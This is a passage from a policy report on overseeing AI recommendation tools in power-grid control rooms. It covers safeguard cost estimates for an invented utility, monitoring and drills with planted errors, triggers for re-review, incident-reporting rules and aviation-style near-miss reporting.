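With the training, 8 of the 20 harmful storm recommendations would get through each year instead of 10, and the total would fall to about 0.41 outages. With the check, the total would fall to about 0.10. The 0.10 figure depends on the assumption that the check and the operators miss different errors, so that operators still catch half of the storm errors that reach them. The table shows what happens if that or another assumption is wrong.

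| Measure | Outages a year |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.51 |
| Training that raises the storm catch rate to 60% | 0.41 |
| Check that blocks 80% of harmful recommendations | 0.10 |
| Same check, but operators catch nothing that it lets through | 0.22 |
| Check that blocks 80% in calm weather but only 20% in storms | 0.40 |
| Check that blocks 80%, plus the training | 0.08 |

The check is better than the training even if operators catch none of the errors that get past it. They might catch none because those errors are the hardest to see, or because they stop looking once they know the software has approved a recommendation. Whether the check still works in storms matters much more. If it uses the same forecast as the AI and blocks only 20% of harmful storm recommendations, it is about as good as the training. If operators also relied on it so heavily that they caught no errors themselves, the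 company would have about 0.82 outages a year, more than without any AI.

The vendor's 80% figure is therefore of little use unless the tests included storms and covered errors caused by bad forecasts as well as bad choices. The company should also ask how often the check blocks harmless recommendations. If it blocked 5% of them, it would stop 49 during the year's 40 storm hours, along with 16 harmful ones. Some of those 49 might have relieved an overload in time.

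Even with training, catching 60% of the harmful storm recommendations would take all of one operator's time and either nearly perfect checking or a good sense of which ones to check first. If calls and alarms take up half of each hour, a second operator would raise the time for checks from 30 minutes an hour to 90, enough for 22 of the 25 recommendations. There would be few extra shifts, with only 40 storm hours a year, but the company would have to keep someone trained and on call. The two operators would also have to check separately.

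Once the company has a good check, the training prevents only about 0.02 more outages a year caused by bad recommendations. The training is still worth keeping for the nights when the AI system fails altogether, which the formula leaves out. On those nights, the check has nothing to examine and the operators have to run the grid.

### The case for acting early

Safeguards cost least when they are added before a company depends on the system they guard. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky build on this idea in *Load-Bearing*, a paper published in December 2026 by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. They argue that AI use in American infrastructure is growing faster than the ability to protect against its risks, and they expect AI to displace human labor gradually, which would leave people fewer chances to step in or change course. They want governments and companies to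 build in resilience now, before it becomes "difficult and prohibitively costly to reverse course or fix problems".

The internet is a fair precedent for AI in critical infrastructure. Utilities began connecting their systems to it in the 1990s and have struggled with cyberattacks ever since, and adding security to old equipment has been slow and expensive. AI could be harder to undo, because operators may lose the skills they need to work without it, and a utility can't restore those skills as quickly as it can disconnect a computer.

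Pendleton and colleagues also write that AI is becoming essential to managing the energy grid. Evidence from control rooms supports a weaker claim, since few AI tools there influence real-time decisions. But if grid companies depend less on AI than the paper suggests, they have more time to act on its advice. One of its writers, Kolasky, may have a commercial interest in the subject. In *From Code to Concrete*, an earlier article that called for stress tests of AI infrastructure, he gave his position as a senior vice president at Exiger, a company that sells risk management products.

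Cost is the obvious objection to resilience, which requires spending now on staff, spare systems and tests to guard against failures that nobody has yet reported from a control room. The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations reported that the state's emergency services office alone expected to spend $4.6 million in the first year of SB 833, mostly on six new positions, their training and software. Small public utilities would struggle to raise such sums. Strict rules can also delay tools that work. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses cites early results in which AI helped utilities reduce fires started by their equipment and warned emergency services sooner.

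Pendleton and colleagues reply that investment in AI is now large enough to pay for resilience. Brian Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research organization RAND, goes further and treats resilience as a competitive advantage. He measures a country's benefit from AI as its gains minus its losses from accidents, misuse and disruption, and uses four scenarios to show how a modest advantage in handling accidents could grow over time. Another RAND paper (2026) proposes making resilience the central goal of AI policy and criticizes the current wait-and-see approach.

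These replies are stronger for a country than for a utility. The money flowing into AI goes mainly to developers and data centers, and a town's electric company can't spend it. Jackson's scenarios illustrate an argument and don't measure anything, but a utility needs to know what a particular safeguard is worth to its own customers.

The invented company can roughly estimate what each safeguard is worth. Suppose customers lose 1,200 megawatt-hours in an average outage, and each megawatt-hour lost costs them $10,000. An outage then costs $12 million, so a check that prevents 0.41 outages a year is worth up to about $4.9 million a year, and training that prevents 0.10 is worth about $1.2 million. If the average outage were only 20 megawatt-hours, the check would be worth about $80,000 a year and the training about $20,000, and the company might reasonably decline to buy an expensive check.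 Whether the cost objection holds therefore depends partly on the size of a utility's outages.

Some precautions are easy enough to be worth taking even when the estimate is this uncertain. The company can include a right to switch off AI features in the contract, keep its older forecasting software running, and have operators work some shifts without the AI while they still remember how. All three get harder with time. After ten years, the supplier has less reason to agree to new terms, the old software no longer matches the grid, and some operators have never worked without the AI.

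## Monitoring after approval and deciding when to review again

Tests before approval show how one version of a system performed with a particular group of operators on the power grid as it was that year. After that, the supplier updates the model, experienced operators retire and customers install solar panels. An agency needs records that show when the evidence behind an approval no longer applies, and it needs to agree in advance which changes reopen the review.

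### What to record

CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies, describe how to monitor a tool that recommends maintenance. Staff log the time, inputs and outputs of everything it does, and use statistical process control to flag unusual predictions. In this technique, which comes from manufacturing, engineers plot a measure over time and investigate when it leaves its normal band or stays on one side of the average for too long. If a forecast of daily peak demand is equally likely to be too high or too low, and each day's error is independent, the chance that it errs in the same direction on ten given days is about 1 in 500. But errors on neighboring days often share a cause, such as a cold week, so a run of ten is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove that the model has drifted.

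The log should flag inputs outside the range of the training data. The hypothetical grid company's log would flag every hour with a forecast temperature below −5°C. The log should also flag unfamiliar combinations of inputs, because wind, temperature and line outages can each be within their usual range but combine in a way that the training data don't cover. If flagged hours become more common every winter, the training data are getting out of date, even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

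Monitoring should report a separate error rate for each operating condition. If the harmful share of the invented company's storm recommendations doubled, the share of harmless recommendations over the whole year would fall only from 99.8% to 99.7%, a change that would be easy to miss on a chart.

The company should also record how long operators take to decide, and how many hours each has spent running the grid without the AI, live or in a simulator. An average across the control room could hide two people on the night shift who have had no practice. If typical decision times in calm weather fell from four minutes to 40 seconds over a year, someone should ask the operators why before the next storm season.

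Near misses are probably the most valuable records. A near miss here is a harmful recommendation that caused no outage, either because the operator refused it or because the grid had enough margin to absorb it. Under the earlier assumptions, the hypothetical company's system makes about 42 harmful recommendations a year. Operators catch 30 and carry out 12, but only one outage results every two years. If the company investigated only outages, it would learn very little about how its system fails.

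Someone has to look for the 12 errors, since nobody complains about an error that did no visible harm. One way is back-testing: running a system on past data and comparing its output with what happened. In November 2026, FERC's enforcement office recommended routine back-testing and auditing to companies that use AI in energy trading, according to Baker Botts' *For The First Time, FERC Provides Compliance Guidance* (2026). The guidance is meant to prevent market manipulation and does not cover control rooms, but grid companies could use the same method to check each month's recommendations from their AI systems.

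### Why refusals fall

Suppose operators at the invented company refuse only harmful recommendations. In a typical year they refuse 10 of the 1,000 recommendations the system makes during storms, and the next year they refuse five. An update may have cut the number of harmful recommendations from 20 to 10, with operators still refusing half of them. Or the system may still have made 20 harmful recommendations, with operators refusing only five.

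The refusal rate is 0.5% in both cases. Operators carry out five harmful recommendations a year if the system has improved, but 15 if they have become less attentive. On the earlier assumptions, this leads to 0.25 storm outages a year in the first case and 0.75 in the second. The drop in refusals could also be luck, because a company that averages 10 refusals a year will have five or fewer in about one year in 15.

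The company can find out by checking the recommendations that operators accepted. Checking all 995 from a year's storms, at four minutes each, would take one engineer about 66 hours. The engineer has more time than the operator did and knows what demand turned out to be. Ideally, the company would mix in the refused recommendations and hide the operators' decisions, so that the engineer doesn't simply agree with them.

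### Planted errors in drills

Simulator drills give a quicker answer because the testers know which recommendations are harmful. Suppose the invented company's operators caught 50% of harmful storm recommendations in the trials before approval, and testers plant *n* new ones a year later. If the true catch rate is *p*, the chance of *x* or fewer catches is

P(X ≤ *x*) = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = 0 to *x*,

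where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* of the *n* errors. If the catch rate is still 50%, operators have only about a 0.1% chance of catching 10 or fewer out of 40, so that result is strong evidence of decline. Catching two or fewer out of eight is also a rate of 25% at best, but has a chance of about 14% even if nothing has changed, so it settles little.

The company should choose the result that will trigger action before the drill. The table compares three possible rules.

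| True storm catch rate | 10 or fewer catches in 40 | 14 or fewer catches in 40 | 2 or fewer catches in 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no change) | 0.1% | 4% | 14% |
| 40% | 4% | 32% | 32% |
| 25% | 58% | 95% | 68% |

A trigger of 10 almost never causes a false alarm, but it misses about four in ten cases where the catch rate has halved. A trigger of 14 detects nearly all of those cases and, with one drill a year, gives a false alarm about once in 25 years. But it would probably miss a fall to 40%, which is roughly where the invented company's AI stops being worth having. Even 150 planted errors would reveal that fall only about three times in four. A company that can't plant that many could combine its results over several years, or with those of other utilities that use the same system.

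These figures treat each planted error as an independent test, so the result is less certain if a few operators account for most of the 40 tests. Testers also have to keep the storms about equally difficult from year to year and stop operators from passing the answers to the next shift. They should count refusals of sound advice, because an operator who refused everything would catch all 40 errors.

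Airports test screeners during live work with software that inserts images of weapons into X-ray scans of real bags, then displays a message identifying them as fake. Missing a test image harms nobody, but a grid operator who followed a deliberately wrong test recommendation could overload a real line.

A bad result does not always mean the company should switch the AI off, because operators who have lost skills may also do worse without it. The company could add a second operator during storms and retrain operators, then test them again.

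### Events that should reopen a review

A model update or a new use should reopen the review, since the approval covers neither. A change at a supplier that indirectly alters the model, such as a new weather service, should also reopen it.

Wider permissions can matter more than a better model, because a system that only gave advice can operate circuit breakers once its account has access to them. The company's security staff may treat this as a routine access request, so the person responsible for the system's approval needs to see such requests too.

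Staff cuts are easy to miss because they don't change the software. If a budget cut removed the invented company's second storm operator, staff would have time to check only seven recommendations an hour, down from 22.

A serious incident should reopen the review, whether it happens at the company or at another one using the same system, even if operators prevented an outage. Changes to the grid can also make the original tests outdated. A large data center, a new high-voltage line or the closure of a power plant can produce power flows on which the model was never trained or tested. The company should report such changes to the reviewer without waiting for the AI's error rate to rise, because a storm may hit before then.

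Small changes can add up without any of them triggering a review. If each of ten updates raised the harmful share by 5%, which is too little to notice in a year's data, the combined increase would be 63%. Testers should compare every new version with the one the agency approved, as well as with the previous one. An expiry date on the approval ensures a new review even when changes are gradual, such as staff retiring or losing practice, and no obvious event would trigger one.

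Most of these triggers do not require a full review, so they should not keep utilities permanently under review or delay useful corrections, as utilities may object. A changed screen layout may need only a short trial with operators, while a new model needs to go through the stored test cases and simulated storms again. An urgent security fix should be installed at once, with the AI restricted to calm weather until the tests are done. Requiring these tests conflicts with the advice of CISA and ASD's ACSC to update models continuously with new operating data. Such updates may keep a model accurate, but a company that makes them faster than it can test them is running an unapproved system.

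### Frequent updates under NERC's rules

NERC's standard on configuration changes, CIP-010, requires grid companies to keep a baseline for their more important protected systems, listing the operating system, installed software and versions, open network ports and security patches. Staff must authorize and document any change to this baseline and check that it hasn't weakened security controls. If a utility installs an AI model as software on one of these systems, each new version will generally count as a change. For this reason, the law firm that wrote the Mondaq article expects companies to have trouble with models that change often.

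Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities*, an article from a consultancy, describes the opposite problem, in which a vendor can change how its AI tool behaves without changing the baseline, so the utility's change management process may never register the update. This could happen when the model runs on the vendor's computers and the utility has installed only a program that displays the results. Because this arrangement requires less paperwork, the utility has a reason to choose it, even though it has less control over the model and more difficulty monitoring it.

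CIP-010 also doesn't require testing whether a new version gives worse advice, so an agency needs its own conditions. It could require the vendor to give notice of every model change and attach a version number to each recommendation. The company could also run a few hundred stored cases every night and compare the answers with those of the approved version. If the answers change but the version number doesn't, the vendor would have to explain why. Language models vary their answers to the same case even when the model hasn't changed, so for them the company would have to run each case several times and check whether the frequency of each answer has shifted.

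FERC approved 11 revised cybersecurity standards in March 2026, and they take effect on April 1, 2028, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026). They accommodate virtualization, in which one physical machine runs several simulated computers. They presumably include the successor to the current rules on changes, which NERC's *CIP-010-5* (2024) sets out in final draft. FERC's order, *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026), raised concerns about the phrase "per system capability", an exception that companies could apply on their own in several provisions. A reviewer should ask whether a company relies on any such exception for an AI tool.

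### Which AI errors a company must report

NERC's event-reporting standard, EOP-004, requires an initial report within about a day of certain serious events, including emergency power cuts of 100 megawatts or more and a complete loss of monitoring or control at a control center for 30 minutes. Under a separate event analysis program, companies and NERC's staff examine the causes of disturbances, and NERC publishes lessons without naming the company. If a bad AI forecast forced the invented company to cut off 400 megawatts in a freeze, the company would have to report the cut, and the analysis might identify the forecast as the cause. The company probably wouldn't have to report a 20-megawatt cut on a mild day under this standard.

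The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will require reports of substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours and of ransom payments within 24 hours. Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026) reports CISA's estimate that the proposed rule would cover about 316,000 organizations. CISA sent the final rule to the White House on October 1, 2026, and it was still under review on November 11, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). The rule is expected to take effect in early 2027, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026), and until then most companies report to CISA voluntarily. CISA's new form for voluntary reports covers malware, hacking techniques, social engineering and insider threats.

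Under the definition quoted in the same National Law Review article, CIRCIA covers an AI error only if it jeopardizes information or an information system "without lawful authority". An AI tool that gives bad advice while doing its assigned job has that authority, so its error would not qualify, however dangerous the advice. An AI agent's entry into another company's computers might qualify, even with no human attacker involved. The final text could change how the definition applies in practice.

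Article 73 of the EU AI Act comes closest to a duty to report AI failures as such. It requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the national authority, including malfunctions that involve no attacker. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious harm to property or the environment, a breach of certain fundamental-rights law, or "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure. A three-hour power cut is serious but arguably reversible, so a regulator may have to decide whether one that hurts nobody counts. For control-room tools, the duty will in practice start in December 2027, along with the other high-risk rules.

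In this example, the invented company's system wrongly recommends opening a line, and the tired operator approves. For the next 20 minutes, losing one more line would black out a city. Then a colleague notices the error and closes the line. The error is neither a cyberattack nor an outage. The table shows how each duty would apply to it, assuming for Article 73 that the company is European.

| Duty | What triggers it | Deadline | Status | The 20-minute error |
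|---|---|---|---|---|
| NERC event reporting | Large cuts, or loss of monitoring or control, among other events | About a day | In force | Not covered |
| CIRCIA | Substantial cyber incident or ransom payment | 72 hours; 24 for a ransom | Final rule under review in November 2026 | Not covered |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious harm, or serious and irreversible disruption | Generally 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for disrupted infrastructure | December 2027 for control-room tools | Not covered |

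None of the three duties would cover such an error. NERC might still learn of it if it also broke an operating limit and the company reported its own violation, but the report would concern the limit and might not mention the AI. A state commission could fix much of this problem by adding near misses to a regular inventory like New York's. It would have to define them narrowly, for example as AI advice that left the grid unable to withstand its next failure, or utilities would report hundreds of trivial cases that made the important ones hard to find.

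### What to publish

In October 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Washington misread an instruction, descended too early and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake on the same approach and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Utilities that share an AI supplier could repeat this pattern if one learns of a dangerous fault and leaves the others to discover it themselves.

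Utilities have reasons not to share details about how their AI systems perform. A detailed report could show an attacker which false reading misleads the AI or which line matters most. Suppliers may regard error rates as trade secrets and forbid customers to disclose them. Lawyers may also worry about liability. According to the Mondaq article, a company could face negligence claims for poor oversight, testing or validation of its AI, and standard insurance may exclude AI-related losses. But a company that keeps no records would find it hard to show that its oversight was adequate.

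Giving different readers different information would resolve much of the conflict between public reporting and security. The public could see how many recommendations a system made, its error rates in calm weather and storms, the share of errors caught in drills, and a short description of each near miss. None of this requires disclosing the names of lines, network diagrams or alarm thresholds. After a near miss, the supplier's other customers need more detail within days, including the model version. An agency could send them a confidential alert and publish a fuller account once the supplier has fixed the fault.

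The risk-file templates that EPRI (2026) plans to produce could make companies' figures comparable. If the templates had standard fields for near misses and drill results, ten companies with the same system could pool their data. A fault that appears once in five years at one company would appear about twice a year across all ten.

Aviation has a working model for collecting reports of near misses that companies would rather not disclose. The TWA crash led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976 with funding from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others report their own mistakes and the hazards they see. NASA's analysts remove names and identifying details, warn the authorities about urgent hazards and put reports in a public database. The FAA regulates the people who report, so it promises not to use their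 reports for enforcement, except in cases of accidents or crimes. It will also generally waive the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reported it within ten days.

The choice of NASA mattered because the FAA had tried to run a scheme itself in 1975, and pilots didn't trust an agency that could take away their licenses. NERC would have the same difficulty with grid operators because it enforces the reliability standards. It does keep its center for sharing information on security threats separate from its enforcement staff, so it could conceivably do the same for reports of AI errors. Operators would probably be more willing to trust a national laboratory or another body without enforcement powers.

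Aviation's voluntary reporting model would need changes for the grid. There are far fewer control rooms than cockpits, so a report that mentions a winter storm and a 10,000-megawatt peak might identify the company even without its name. Operators who approve bad advice may also never find out, unlike pilots who nearly hit a mountain, so companies would have to contribute what their engineers discover in later checks as well as operators' own reports. Voluntary reports also can't show how common an error is, because nobody knows how many people stayed silent. An agency that wants error rates still has to order utilities to supply them.
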